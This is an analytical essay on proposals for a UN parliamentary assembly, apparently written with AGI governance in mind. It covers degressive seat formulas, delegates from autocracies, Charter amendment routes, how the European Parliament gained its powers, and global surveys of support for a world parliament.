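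Its compromise is degressive proportionality, under which larger countries get more seats but fewer per inhabitant. Many rules fit that description. The Global Challenges Foundation's proposal gives each state two seats and distributes the rest by population, up to a total of 800. With 193 member states, the first step uses up 386 seats and leaves 414, so a country's entitlement is

seats = 2 + 414 × *p*

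where *p* is its share of the population of all the member states. India's share is 0.179, which gives it 76 seats after rounding. The first two seats matter a great deal to a very small country and hardly at all to India, and that is what makes the rule degressive.

Other rules favour small countries more. Pukelsheim's *Composition of the European Parliament* (2024) also starts with equal base seats, four for each of the 27 countries in its example, then distributes the remaining 612 using scaled-down population figures. One way to scale populations down is to take their square roots. India has about 36 times as many people as Canada, but the square root of its population is only six times as large.

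Joseph Schwartzberg, an American geographer, had a different problem in mind. In *Revitalizing the United Nations* (Schwartzberg, 2004), he wanted the General Assembly to make binding decisions in certain fields, and he thought one vote per state bore no relation to real power. He therefore proposed to weight each government's vote:

WV = (P + C + M) / 3

P is the country's percentage of the population of all UN members, and C is its percentage of the UN budget. M is each country's equal share of the membership, now 1/193, or 0.52 per cent. For the United States, the average is (4.2 + 22 + 0.5) / 3, or 8.9 per cent.

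Schwartzberg designed these weights for governments, but they can also apply to seats in a parliament. Two of the four models in Bummel's study also take budget contributions into account. The table compares the rules for five countries. It uses UN population figures for 2025, when the member states had about 8.2 billion people, and the budget shares that the General Assembly set for 2025 to 2027.

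| Country | Population (millions) | Equal seats | Strictly proportional | Degressive (two seats each, rest by population) | Schwartzberg's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,464 | 0.5% | 17.9% | 9.5% | 6.5% |
| United States | 347 | 0.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Japan | 123 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Canada | 40 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Tuvalu | 0.0095 | 0.5% | 0.0001% | 0.25% | 0.17% |

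A country's share of the votes divided by its share of the world's population gives the voting weight of each inhabitant, where 1 is the world average.

| One inhabitant of | Equal seats | Strictly proportional | Degressive | Schwartzberg's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.03 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| United States | 0.12 | 1 | 0.59 | 2.1 |
| Japan | 0.35 | 1 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| Canada | 1.1 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
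| Tuvalu | 4,500 | 1 in theory, 0 in practice | 2,200 | 1,500 |

Tuvalu would get no seats in practice under strict proportionality because its share is about a thousandth of a seat. Canada does equally well under the first three rules because its population is close to the average for member states.

Under the degressive rule, a Tuvaluan would have about 4,000 times as much representation as an Indian, in a body meant to represent people as equals. Tuvalu's two delegates would seldom change a result, but the 128 least populous states together would hold about 36 per cent of the seats with only 8 per cent of the world's people. Such inequality can also weaken a parliament's claim to authority. In 2009 the German Federal Constitutional Court gave the unequal weight of votes as one reason why the European Parliament could not speak for a single European people.

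Schwartzberg's formula is open to the older objection that votes should not depend on money. It makes an American count for nearly six times as much as an Indian, mainly because of what the US government pays. Schwartzberg defended it on practical grounds. The 158 countries that would lose influence would still have 38 per cent of the votes, and he thought that share of an assembly with real powers was worth more to them than 83 per cent of a powerless one. Anyone setting fixed voting weights in an AGI project would face the same choice between weighting by population and weighting by financial contribution.

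The formula also responds to changes in wealth. In 2004 it gave the United States a weight of 9.1 per cent, China 7.7 and Japan 7.3. China now pays about 20 per cent of the budget, so its weight would rise to 12.6 per cent, well ahead of the United States, while Japan's would fall to 3.0. Schwartzberg hoped that his rule would encourage governments to pay what they owed. Under a version that counted only money received, the United States would drop to about 1.6 per cent if it paid nothing.

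The Global Governance Forum's draft uses only population, not money, to allocate seats. It guarantees every state two seats, caps any state at 10 per cent of the total and allows between 400 and 800 members, with a limit of 600 for the first ten years. It leaves the exact formula to a separate protocol, which is easier to amend than a charter.

The size of the assembly strongly affects how closely its seats can follow population. At 400 seats, guaranteeing each state two would leave only 14 to distribute by population, and India would have four or five seats in total. At 600, India would have about 40, or 6.7 per cent. A government that disliked representing people equally could get much of what it wanted by arguing for a smaller, cheaper assembly.

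National parliaments already use a degressive rule among themselves. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments with no formal authority at the UN, gives each member ten votes, plus more for larger populations. Its *Provisional table showing the allocation of votes at the 147th Assembly* lists 21 votes for Bangladesh and 10 for Andorra, although Bangladesh has about 2,400 times as many people. Large countries may accept such a rule more easily when the votes are not binding.

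### Delegates from unfree states

The campaign would let every UN member take part, including dictatorships. The assembly is meant to give the UN democratic legitimacy, which is an argument for admitting only representatives who have won free elections. But that would deny representation to people in dictatorships, who already lack a voice at home. The Global Governance Forum calls this trade-off painful but chooses inclusion, noting that the UN itself began with authoritarian members.

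The campaign proposes several safeguards. Delegates would have to come from the country's parliament, including its opposition, and could not be appointed by the government. The assembly might judge whether its own members were independent. Secret ballots would make it harder for governments to check how their delegates had voted, and the rules could forbid governments from recalling them. Like Archibugi, the campaign also hopes that taking part would have a democratising effect.

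These rules would help most in partly free countries, where an opposition exists and an international post might give it some protection. China's National People's Congress has no opposition to choose from. In March 2023 its members re-elected Xi Jinping as president by 2,952 votes to none, in what was formally a secret ballot. In Saudi Arabia, the king appoints all 150 members of the Consultative Assembly. The campaign's rules would entitle the country to seats, but nobody there could legitimately fill them.

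Secret voting also makes delegates from free countries less accountable to their voters. A ballot that hides a Chinese delegate's vote from Beijing would also prevent voters in Toronto from finding out how their own delegate voted, even though she is supposed to answer to them.

The campaign also replies that most delegates would come from electoral democracies. Bummel put the share at between 56.9 and 67.1 per cent, depending on the model. He used ratings by Freedom House, an American research group that has recorded a worldwide decline in freedom every year since. The share also depends heavily on how a few large countries are classified. In 2021 the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that measures democracy, reclassified India as an "electoral autocracy". India would have 9.5 per cent of the seats under the degressive rule above, and subtracting that from Bummel's lowest figure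 would put the democracies in the minority.

The balance of power would also depend on how delegates voted. China would have more than 70 seats under the same rule, and its delegates would probably vote together. The 20 American delegates would include Republicans and Democrats, who might well vote against each other. Democracies could therefore hold most of the seats and still lose to a smaller group that voted together. If the assembly were only advisory, the harm would be limited to embarrassing resolutions. If it had binding powers, governments that had never faced a free election could help decide what the citizens of democracies must do, and better procedures would only partly solve that problem.

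### Three legal routes

The quickest way to set up the assembly is through Article 22 of the UN Charter, which lets the General Assembly create any subsidiary bodies it thinks it needs. Louis Sohn, a former American delegate to the conference that founded the UN, suggested this route decades ago, according to the campaign's *Milestones*. A resolution would need at most a two-thirds majority, and nobody could veto it. The General Assembly used Article 22 in 2006 to establish the Human Rights Council, by a vote of 170 to 4, with the United States voting against.

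The campaign expects the UN's regular budget to pay for the assembly. The United States is responsible for 22 per cent of that budget, and it has withheld contributions before and could do so again. A resolution also could not oblige Congress to send members.

The larger limitation is that the General Assembly cannot give a new body powers it lacks, and it can mostly only make recommendations. The campaign accepts this in *The implementation of a UN Parliamentary Assembly*.

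Advice and most forms of scrutiny fit within that limit. So does consulting the International Court of Justice, because the Charter lets the General Assembly authorise other UN bodies to request legal opinions. Joint decisions are more difficult. The Charter gives the budget to the General Assembly, which could promise never to pass one that the parliamentarians had rejected, but a later majority might break the promise. There is some precedent for a stronger commitment, since the Court advised in 1954 that the General Assembly had to honour the judgments of a staff tribunal it had set up. But that opinion concerned disputes between the UN and its employees, and would not help an assembly that wanted to give orders to a state or a company.

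Giving the assembly real legislative power over every UN member would require amending the Charter. Under Article 108, two-thirds of the members (currently 129) must adopt an amendment, and two-thirds, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must then ratify it under their own constitutions. In the United States, ratification normally requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Article 109 also allows two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council to call a conference to review the whole Charter. A permanent member can't prevent the conference from meeting, but its recommendations need the same ratifications, so any of the five can still block them.

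The record of amending the UN Charter gives little reason for optimism. All the amendments date from the 1960s and 1970s, and the last took effect in 1973. They enlarged the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council and adjusted the voting majorities to match, but took no power away from the permanent members. The founders expected a thorough review of the Charter, and in 1955 the General Assembly agreed in principle to hold a review conference, but governments have never convened one.

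Governments could instead create the assembly through a separate treaty. Willing states would negotiate its statute, bring it into force once enough of them had ratified it, and then ask the General Assembly for a cooperation agreement with the UN. This needs neither a UN majority at the start nor the consent of any permanent member. The parties could even let the assembly make laws that bind them, as the members of the European Union have done with their parliament. But the treaty would not bind countries that stayed out, and the United States could stay out, as it has from the International Criminal Court.

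An advisory assembly would be the easiest body to create, but it could not bind anyone. The United States could not veto its creation, but could ignore its advice. The United States would have to obey a legislature created by amending the UN Charter, but the amendment would require its agreement.

Some reformers accept this and propose reform in stages. *World Parliamentary Assembly* recommends an advisory second chamber until governments reform the General Assembly itself. That is sensible as long as the interim body is worth having even without the later reform, since the wait could be very long.

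### Binding powers and the nature of the UN

The Global Governance Forum tries to make binding powers acceptable by keeping them very narrow. Under its draft, the General Assembly and the Parliamentary Assembly could together make law only when an urgent situation threatened the survival of the human species "in whole or in part". Four-fifths of each assembly would have to agree. A measure could apply directly to companies as well as states, but it could not single out a country, restrict anyone more than necessary or violate established human rights. The International Court of Justice would make the final decision on whether it was lawful. The draft mentions environmental catastrophe, weapons of mass destruction and pandemics. It does not list AI, but its wording would cover an AI system that threatened to kill people on that scale.

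No single country could block such a law, but a fairly small group could. In the General Assembly, 39 governments would be enough, and the 39 least populous members have fewer than 20 million inhabitants between them. In a parliamentary assembly of 800, it would take 161 delegates. Under the degressive rule, the delegates of China, India and the United States could block the law if they all voted against it. So the power could be used only when nearly everyone already accepted that the danger was real. By then, as the UN's scientific panel has warned about AI, it might be too late to act.

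The draft would also let the two assemblies override a Security Council veto if two-thirds of each agreed. The permanent members would have to ratify that change as well. The Global Governance Forum's *Protocols Complementary to the Second United Nations Charter*, which followed in November 2025, calls this a wager that the five members would rather stay in a system where their vetoes can be challenged than risk isolation. It looks like a poor bet for now, given President Trump's hostility to any global control of AI.

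Some also argue on legal grounds that a law-making assembly would replace the UN rather than reform it, even if the new organisation kept the name. The UN is an organisation of states, whose governments decide what obligations to accept. If a majority of individual delegates could help impose a law on a state that had voted against it, the system would no longer be based on state consent.

The campaign answers that a parliamentary assembly would not change the UN's nature, because governments would keep running the existing bodies. The Global Governance Forum says much the same about its own draft. This is plainly right for an advisory assembly, since the General Assembly would lose nothing by hearing its advice. The argument is less convincing for a chamber that makes law, and the campaigners do not always make it. Brauer and Bummel (2020), in *A United Nations Parliamentary Assembly*, expect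 the elected world parliament to come with "an overhaul of the UN and related institutions".

Replacing the UN isn't necessarily wrong if its members agree to it. The European Parliament started as a consultative assembly and gained its powers through a series of treaties that every member state ratified. This supports the campaign's belief that a modest body can grow into a more powerful one, but each important step needed the agreement of governments, including those that stood to lose some control. Even if an advisory UN assembly earned great respect over fifty years, it would still need the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate before it could make a law that bound the United States.

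## What the campaign and existing international parliaments have achieved

When governments founded the League of Nations, and later the UN, somebody proposed adding a parliament. According to the Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly, the British delegation suggested one for the League at the Versailles peace talks after the First World War. Germany also had a plan, which *A World Parliament* (Leinen and Bummel, 2024) includes in its history of the idea. Governments instead gave the League an assembly of their own delegates.

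In November 1945, a month after the UN Charter took effect, the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, called for a study of a world assembly that people everywhere would elect directly. In a 1947 open letter, Albert Einstein made a narrower proposal that voters elect their countries' delegates to the existing General Assembly, so that the delegates would be freer to follow their consciences. Critics in both the United States and the Soviet Union condemned his proposal, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Albert Einstein was right*. The idea remained marginal for most of the Cold War.

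### Nineteen years of campaigning

The present campaign started in 2007 with an appeal that about 400 members of parliament from 70 countries had endorsed. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, a former UN Secretary-General, sent a message of support. According to the Campaign for UN Parliamentary Assembly's *Support* page, more than 1,800 current and former members of parliament have now endorsed the appeal. That is a respectable number, though roughly 44,000 people sit in national parliaments at any one time.

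Several international parliaments have also endorsed the proposal, including the Pan-African Parliament, the Latin American Parliament and the East African Legislative Assembly. Both chambers of Argentina's Congress have endorsed it too. Most of this support comes from legislators, who might gain a role at the UN, but governments would decide whether to create the assembly, and they might lose some control if they did.

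The European Parliament has been the campaign's most prominent supporter. In 2017 it asked the European Union's governments to encourage a debate at the UN on the proposal for a UN parliamentary assembly. Democracy Without Borders reported that they ignored the request, except that Ireland's foreign minister said his country was open to the idea. The European Parliament's *Recommendation to the Council on the 73rd Session*, passed in July 2018 by 390 votes to 103, went further and asked governments to advocate the assembly. Jo Leinen, a German member who had initiated the call, wanted them to take "an active role", according to the Campaign for UN Parliamentary Assembly's *European lawmakers call for a UN Parliamentary Assembly* (2018).

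After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, in *The EU and the defence of multilateralism*, the European Parliament asked only for "a body within the UN system" to make global governance more democratic. Its *Recommendation on the 81st session of the United Nations General Assembly* (May 2026) does not mention a parliamentary assembly. Instead, Parliament asks for limits on the Security Council veto and a permanent seat for the European Union. Parliament is also worried about the UN's "financial collapse", which may explain why it no longer proposes a new and expensive body.

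Government support has come mainly from individual ministers. Malta's foreign minister endorsed the assembly at a Commonwealth summit in 2013. Malaysia's foreign minister, Saifuddin bin Abdullah, endorsed it in a newspaper article in 2022 and left office later that year. The milestones the campaign has listed over nearly two decades do not include any government submitting a resolution to the UN to create the assembly.

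Switzerland looked like the best prospect because a majority of its parliamentarians had signed an open letter asking the UN to examine the idea of an assembly, and an early government report was supportive. But the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council adopts report on postulate* (2020) concluded that an assembly was not realistic. The government accepted that one could improve political dialogue and parliamentary oversight, but it saw no general democratic deficit at the UN and no broad international support.

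It added that an assembly would not be entirely in Switzerland's interest, because countries with small populations might lose influence. Switzerland has 0.5 per cent of the votes in the General Assembly and would have about 0.3 per cent of the seats in the new assembly under the Global Challenges Foundation's degressive rule. If a rich, neutral democracy with a long tradition of referendums is worried about losing influence, many other small states probably will be too.

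In April 2021 the campaign joined a wider alliance called "We The Peoples", which more than 200 organisations and networks now support. The alliance called for a parliamentary assembly, a procedure for citizens to put proposals on the UN's agenda by petition, and a senior UN envoy for civil society. Its best opportunity came at the Summit of the Future in September 2024, when governments met in New York to agree on UN reforms. The Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly reported that 160 civil society groups wrote to governments before the summit in favour of the assembly.

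The governments' agreement, the Pact for the Future, did not create one. Instead, Action 55 of the Pact promised more engagement with national parliaments, building on the UN's work with their existing association, the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU). The IPU (2024) welcomed this. Its main event at the UN is a yearly hearing. According to the *Summary report by the Inter-Parliamentary Union of the 2026 Parliamentary Hearing* (2026), about 141 parliamentarians from 46 countries, fewer than a quarter of UN members, attended the February 2026 hearing. They heard experts and discussed UN reform for two days.

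As of late 2026, the proposal still has support, mostly from campaigners. A civil society declaration on the UN's development goals has asked governments to consider a UN parliamentary body, according to the Campaign for UN Parliamentary Assembly's *Civil society declaration on SDG16 backs a UN parliamentary body*. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, has said she is "attracted by the concept". No such body exists, and no government is leading an effort to create one.

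### How the European Parliament gained its powers

The campaign's hope that an advisory assembly would gain power over time rests largely on the precedent of the European Parliament. Leinen and Bummel begin their discussion of how a global assembly could evolve with European integration, so it matters how that parliament gained its power.

In 1952 six countries set up the European Coal and Steel Community. Its nine-member executive, the High Authority, could tax and fine coal and steel companies directly. An assembly supervised the High Authority, and national parliaments chose its 78 members from their own ranks. The assembly could not make laws, but it could dismiss the whole High Authority by a two-thirds majority, so it was never purely advisory. A new UN assembly would have no such power and no comparably powerful executive to supervise.

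The Treaty of Rome extended the assembly's work to a common market in 1958. Governments now had to ask its opinion before adopting many laws, though they could ignore it. This right to be consulted was the second grade of institutional voice, and the assembly remained at about that level for twelve years.

The European Parliament next gained some power over the Community's budget. Member states had funded the Community through national contributions, which their own parliaments approved. In 1970 they agreed to replace these with revenue that belonged to the Community, mainly customs duties and farm levies. National parliaments would no longer control that money, and the Dutch parliament in particular insisted that an elected body should. Member states therefore gave the European Parliament the final say over a small part of the budget, which excluded farm subsidies, by far the largest item.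 A treaty signed in 1975 allowed it to reject the whole budget.

The change also depended on who governed France. When the Community's executive proposed a similar package in 1965, President Charles de Gaulle withdrew French ministers from Community meetings for about half a year. He resigned in 1969, and the governments reached their agreement a year later.

Direct elections took even longer. The founding treaties had provided for them, and the assembly drafted a plan in 1960, but governments did not act on it until 1974. That year the new French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, wanted regular summits of national leaders. Smaller countries feared that the summits would strengthen the largest governments, and the deal included direct elections. Voters in nine democracies elected 410 members in June 1979. In December the new Parliament rejected the Community's budget for the first time.

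The European Court of Justice then strengthened the Parliament's right to be consulted. In 1980 it annulled a regulation on isoglucose, a sweetener made from starch, because the governments had adopted it in 1979 without waiting for the Parliament's opinion. Governments could still disregard that opinion, but they had to wait for it before acting, so the Parliament could now delay a law to win concessions. This worked because the Court's judgments bound every member state.

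The European Parliament gained its first real part in law-making in 1987, through a treaty designed to complete the single market. To pass hundreds of market rules quickly, governments had agreed to decide most of them by majority vote. A national parliament could no longer stop such a rule by telling its minister to veto it, which strengthened the case for giving the European Parliament a say. If the European Parliament rejected a proposal under the new procedure, the governments could overrule it only unanimously.

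In 1993 the Maastricht Treaty let the European Parliament veto laws in fifteen fields. But if negotiations between the Parliament and the governments failed, the governments could bring back their own text, which would become law unless an absolute majority of the Parliament voted it down. In response, the Parliament changed its own rules to require a vote on rejecting any such text, and in 1994 it rejected one on telephone services. The governments gave up this power in their next treaty, which took effect in 1999. In 2009 another treaty made joint law-making the normal procedure for most European legislation.

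The process took more than half a century and is still incomplete. The Parliament has no vote on the common foreign and security policy, where governments mostly keep their vetoes. It has generally gained the most power in areas where governments had already agreed to decide by majority vote. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to apply the model to AGI, which the US government would probably treat as a matter of national security.

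### Parliaments that stayed weak

The European Parliament is best compared with the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which also meets in Strasbourg and still cannot make law more than 75 years after it first met. That was in 1949, three years before the first meeting of the assembly that became the European Parliament. The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union, has 46 member states, and works mainly on human rights and democracy. Like the European Parliament's predecessor, its assembly consists of national parliamentarians, and the early members of both came from many of the same countries and parties.

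The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe is mainly an advisory body, but it has had influence. It proposed a human rights convention in its first year, and governments signed one in 1950. It elects the judges of the European Court of Human Rights, and in the 1990s it helped end executions in much of eastern Europe by making a halt to them a condition of joining the Council. An advisory body can achieve a good deal when countries want to join its organisation and it has a say in admitting them. A UN parliamentary assembly would not have that leverage, because the UN has already admitted nearly every country.

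The Council's assembly also shows how a large contributor can exert pressure by withholding money. The assembly suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, and Russia stopped paying its share of the Council's budget in 2017. In 2019 the assembly restored the delegation's rights, although Russia still held Crimea. The Council expelled Russia only after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States pays a far larger share of the UN's budget than Russia paid of the Council's, and could put similar pressure on an assembly that criticised its AI policy.

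African governments wrote the European idea of gradual growth into the founding protocol of the Pan-African Parliament, an organ of the African Union that opened in 2004 with five members from each country's legislature. Under the protocol, the parliament should eventually have full legislative powers and directly elected members, but should begin as an advisory body, which it still is. In 2014 African leaders adopted a revised text, the Malabo Protocol, which needs 28 ratifications to take effect. Ten years later it had only about half of them. Even the new protocol would mainly let the parliament draft model laws on subjects chosen by heads of state, and national governments could decide whether to adopt them.

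Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, similarly promised that voters would elect all members of its parliament by 2014. Of the four founding countries, only Paraguay and Argentina have held direct elections, and governments have repeatedly postponed the deadline for the others. The parliament, which first met in Montevideo in 2007, can suggest laws and is entitled to a reply. The African and South American cases suggest that a commitment in the founding treaty is not enough to bring about direct elections. Europe's commitment also went unfulfilled for years, until it became part of a bargain between governments.

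One body outside Europe, the East African Legislative Assembly, does share in making law. The assembly, which opened in 2001, passes bills for the East African Community on matters such as customs and trade. The Community's founding treaty gave it legislative power from the beginning, rather than only an advisory role. The treaty also requires the heads of state to assent to each bill, and any one of them can block it. The example suggests that supporters of a world parliament should care at least as much about its initial powers as about the chance that those powers will grow.

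### Why governments set up parliaments with so little power

These cases could be unrepresentative, so it helps to look at a larger set. In *The rise of international parliamentary institutions*, Rocabert, Schimmelfennig and colleagues (2018) examined 73 significant international organisations between 1945 and 2010 to find out why governments create parliamentary bodies. Parliaments are not especially good at the jobs for which governments usually set up international organisations. They have no special expertise in subjects such as fishing quotas, and they are poor judges of whether states keep their promises because their members may not want to expose their own countries.

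Twenty-five of the organisations had a parliamentary body. The kind of organisation mattered most. Rocabert and colleagues call an organisation "general-purpose" if its treaty leaves the list of aims open and refers to building a regional community, as the European Union's does. A "task-specific" organisation has a defined job, such as regulating trade or defence. Of the 31 general-purpose organisations, 22 (71 per cent) had a parliamentary body, compared with only 3 of the 42 task-specific ones (7 per cent).

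They then tested other explanations using 217 occasions when governments revised an organisation's treaty and could have added or abolished a parliament. After they matched similar organisations, being general-purpose raised the probability of having a parliament by 27 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 15 to 39. Organisations with more democratic members were also more likely to have one, but this result disappeared when the researchers measured democracy with a different dataset. They found no clear link between having a parliament and how much authority governments had delegated to an organisation's staff.

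The researchers acknowledge that their data cannot establish cause and effect. When they also controlled for the number of member states and the worldwide level of democracy, the link with purpose remained the largest in the model but became statistically uncertain. They therefore studied two organisations closely, choosing each because its members' politics would have predicted the opposite outcome.

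In 1993, when few of its members were democracies, the Economic Community of West African States decided to create a parliament. It had recently sent troops into Liberia's civil war and was redesigning itself as a broader regional community. The committee drafting the reform borrowed heavily from the European Union. The parliament did not meet until 2001, and governments have never held the direct elections they promised.

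Most members of the Pacific Islands Forum, by contrast, are democracies, but they have never given it a parliament. New Zealand proposed one in 1985 and Vanuatu raised a similar idea in 1995, but neither got far. Smaller island states did not want to hand more authority to a regional body they thought Australia and New Zealand would dominate. When the Forum faced criticism in the 2000s, it consulted civil society groups instead.

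Rocabert and colleagues conclude that governments create international parliaments largely to make their organisations look democratic, and give up very little by keeping the parliaments weak. The powers they grant fit this explanation. Most of the 25 bodies can only receive information and offer advice, or have no rights at all. Only the European and East African parliaments share in law-making, and only the European and Central American parliaments hold a veto. Just six of the bodies have to be consulted before governments change the organisation's treaty.

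The finding most relevant to the campaign's claim is that only about five of the 25 bodies (20 per cent) had gained powers after their creation, and those gains were typically small. Supporters can fairly answer that many of the others were young, since most of the growth in the number of parliaments came after 1990 and the data end in 2010. The European Parliament took 35 years to gain even a weak role in law-making. But the parliaments created in the 1990s are now approaching that age, and the best-known ones outside Europe have not developed as it did.

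The data are also somewhat encouraging for the campaign. None of the 25 bodies had been abolished, although governments came close to abolishing the Andean parliament in 2013. Most can debate any subject and write their own rules. A UN assembly would therefore probably survive, and its members would have some freedom to decide what to discuss and how to work. But Rocabert and colleagues warn that a powerless parliament may lend an organisation legitimacy it has not earned. An assembly that held hearings on AGI could let governments say they had consulted the world's people without giving the assembly any say in decisions.

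### Which European conditions hold worldwide

Any assembly could use some of what helped the European Parliament. Members of a UN assembly could use their rules of procedure as cleverly as the Europeans did, work with sympathetic national parliaments, and insist that the founding text include a date for direct elections. But these steps helped in Europe because the Parliament already had some power to build on, and the more important conditions are mostly missing at the UN.

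The assembly would have little to supervise. No UN official can fine an AI company the way the High Authority could fine a steel company. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but its permanent members are unlikely to let parliamentarians oversee them. Unlike European governments in the single market, UN members have kept their vetoes over binding UN law, so a national parliament can usually still stop its country from accepting a new obligation. The UN also relies on contributions from governments and has no substantial tax revenue of its own.

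The European Parliament could also rely on a court that every member state had to obey, while a UN assembly could get only advisory opinions from the International Court of Justice. Europe's governments revised their treaties five times between 1986 and 2007, and each revision gave the Parliament a chance to ask for more power. The UN Charter, by contrast, has not changed since 1973.

Spain and Portugal could join the European Community only after their dictatorships had ended, so voters in every member state could choose their representatives freely. The UN does not require its members to be democracies. In *Albert Einstein was right*, the historian R. S. Deese, who supports the assembly, argues that it must remain advisory until free and fair elections choose all its members. This safeguard is sensible, but it would let a single dictatorship keep the assembly advisory for as long as the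 dictatorship lasted.

A treaty on AI could supply some of the missing conditions. If governments created an agency that could license large training runs, inspect laboratories and charge developers fees, it would have real power for a parliament to supervise and money that no national parliament controlled. The argument that won the European Parliament its budget powers would then apply to AI. But the agency would be task-specific, and task-specific organisations rarely have a parliament. Governments would be more likely to add a panel of experts or seats for industry and campaign groups.

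Even with every condition in place, the European timetable would be slow for AGI. If the UN set up an advisory assembly in 2027 and it gained power as fast as the European Parliament did, it would have a weak role in law-making for the first time in 2062.

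## What people around the world think of a world parliament

Governments have done little to create a world parliament, but two large surveys of about 160,000 people in total have found widespread public support for one. Much of this support is lukewarm, and it depends on how researchers describe the institution. Many scholars had assumed that the public would not want a world parliament. The surveys also cast doubt on a 2011 claim by James Yunker, who favours a world government, that a large majority of the world's population rejected the idea. He offered no data for the claim, which predates both surveys.

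### How descriptions change the answer

Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, ran an experiment with more than 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021. Within each country, they randomly assigned respondents to groups that read different descriptions of a world government. One group read only about "the establishment of a world government". A second read that it would be democratic, with people worldwide represented through elections or other kinds of participation. A third read that it would have the right and the power to deal with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, while national governments kept control of everything else. The fullest description combined the second and third. In 2021, some groups in ten countries read about the coronavirus pandemic instead of those issues.

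Respondents chose one of six answers, ranging from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". There was no neutral answer, but people could skip the question. The table gives the percentage who chose one of the three supportive answers.

| Description of the world government | Each country counts equally | Countries count by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48 | 58 |
| Democratic | 67 | 71 |
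| Deals with global issues | 66 | 69 |
| Deals with issues like the pandemic | 64 | 69 |
| Democratic and deals with global issues | 69 | 72 |
| Democratic and deals with issues like the pandemic | 72 | 74 |

When countries were weighted equally, either addition raised support by nearly 20 points, but both together raised it only slightly more. Perhaps the phrase "world government" alone makes people think of a global tyrant, and any reassurance helps. Majorities in 11 of the 17 countries rejected the version without details. In Australia, for example, 53 per cent opposed it, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Citizens Worldwide (Including Australia) Support a Democratic World Government*, while about two-thirds supported the fullest version. The population-weighted figures are higher partly because China and India have two-thirds of the 17 countries' people.

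The United States was the only country where no version had majority support. Of the Americans who answered, 70 per cent opposed the version without details and 55 per cent opposed the fullest one. Support for the fullest version was next lowest in Russia, at 56 per cent, and Argentina, at 58 per cent.

### A survey of 101 countries

In September 2025 the polling company Nira Data surveyed more than 117,000 people online in countries with 90 per cent of the world's population. It asked whether they were for or against creating "a citizen-elected World Parliament to handle global issues". Democracy Without Borders' *Global Public Opinion on a World Parliament* (2026) gives the result as 40 per cent in favour, 27 per cent against and 33 per cent neutral.

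Supporters outnumbered opponents in 85 countries. Türkiye and Mozambique were the most favourable, with 57 and 58 per cent in support, and sub-Saharan Africa was the most favourable region. Opponents outnumbered supporters in 16 countries, all democracies and most of them rich. Austria had the widest gap, at 11 points, followed by the United Kingdom at 10 and the United States at 8. In Canada and Chile the gap was less than one point, which is effectively a tie in samples of about 1,000 people.

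Income divided people more than any other characteristic the pollsters recorded. People with above-average incomes opposed a world parliament by 48 per cent to 29 per cent, while those with below-average incomes favoured it by 43 per cent to 20 per cent. Democracy Without Borders suggests that people with little power at home or in the world see a chance to gain some, while comfortable people see something to lose. This explanation fits most of the results, although unemployed people were much less enthusiastic than people with full-time jobs.

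Democracy Without Borders commissioned the survey and, as the campaign's coordinator, had a stake in the results. Even so, the question was fairly even-handed, and the group published the unfavourable results along with the rest. In the group's *Global survey*, its director, Andreas Bummel, said people were "ready to expand democratic representation to the global scale", which is a lot to conclude from 40 per cent support. The full report is more careful and accepts that some neutral respondents could turn against the idea.

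Nira adjusted the national results for age and gender but not for education. The highest education group made up 56 per cent of respondents, and supporters barely outnumbered opponents there. In the lowest group, supporters led by 27 points, so a sample with more of these people would probably have shown higher support. The survey was conducted online, so it doesn't show what people without internet access think.

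### Why the two surveys differ

The obvious explanation for the gap between 72 and 40 per cent is that Nira offered a neutral answer and Ghassim and Pauli did not. Many of Ghassim and Pauli's respondents might have chosen one. With each country counting equally, 28 per cent only "somewhat" supported the fullest version and 14 per cent only "somewhat" opposed it. If Nira's neutral third had split in the same two-to-one ratio, support in its survey would have been about 62 per cent.

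Removing the neutral answers gives a similar global figure, but the results for individual countries are less consistent. All figures in this table are percentages.

| Country | Support for Ghassim and Pauli's fullest version | Nira: support | Nira: neutral | Nira: oppose | Nira: support without neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 82 | 43 | 40 | 17 | 72 |
| Türkiye | 73 | 57 | 24 | 19 | 75 |
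| France | 67 | 29 | 39 | 32 | 48 |
| United Kingdom | 64 | 25 | 41 | 34 | 42 |
| Russia | 56 | 38 | 36 | 27 | 59 |
| United States | 45 | 27 | 38 | 35 | 43 |
| All countries surveyed, by population | 72 | 40 | 33 | 27 | 60 |

The neutral answer accounts for nearly all of the difference in Türkiye, Russia and the United States, but a gap of about 20 points remains in France and the United Kingdom. The wording may explain some of that gap. The fullest version of Ghassim and Pauli's question named the problems a world government would deal with and said that national governments would keep control of everything else. Nira's question included neither examples nor limits. But it asked about a parliament, which probably sounds less alarming than a government, and that should have raised support. Opinion may also have changed, since the British answers in the earlier study date from 2018 and the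 French ones from 2021.

Americans gave similar answers both times because many of them skipped the question when Ghassim and Pauli's study offered no neutral option. Thirty-one per cent did so, compared with 1 per cent or less everywhere else except the United Kingdom, where the pollster offered "don't know". If Americans skipped the fullest version of the question as often as the other versions, then about 31 per cent of the whole sample supported it, 38 per cent opposed it and 31 per cent gave no answer. That is close to Nira's result six years later.

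### Little sense of a democratic deficit

People can support a world parliament without feeling wronged by its absence. For *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit*, Ghassim asked people in the same 17 countries how democratic they thought world affairs were. In two rounds of the survey, 63 and 64 per cent described international organisations such as the UN and the World Bank as at least "rather democratic". For world politics as a whole, the figures were 49 and 54 per cent. Most people thought both were more democratic than developing democracies such as South Africa, but tended to rank them below advanced ones such as Germany.
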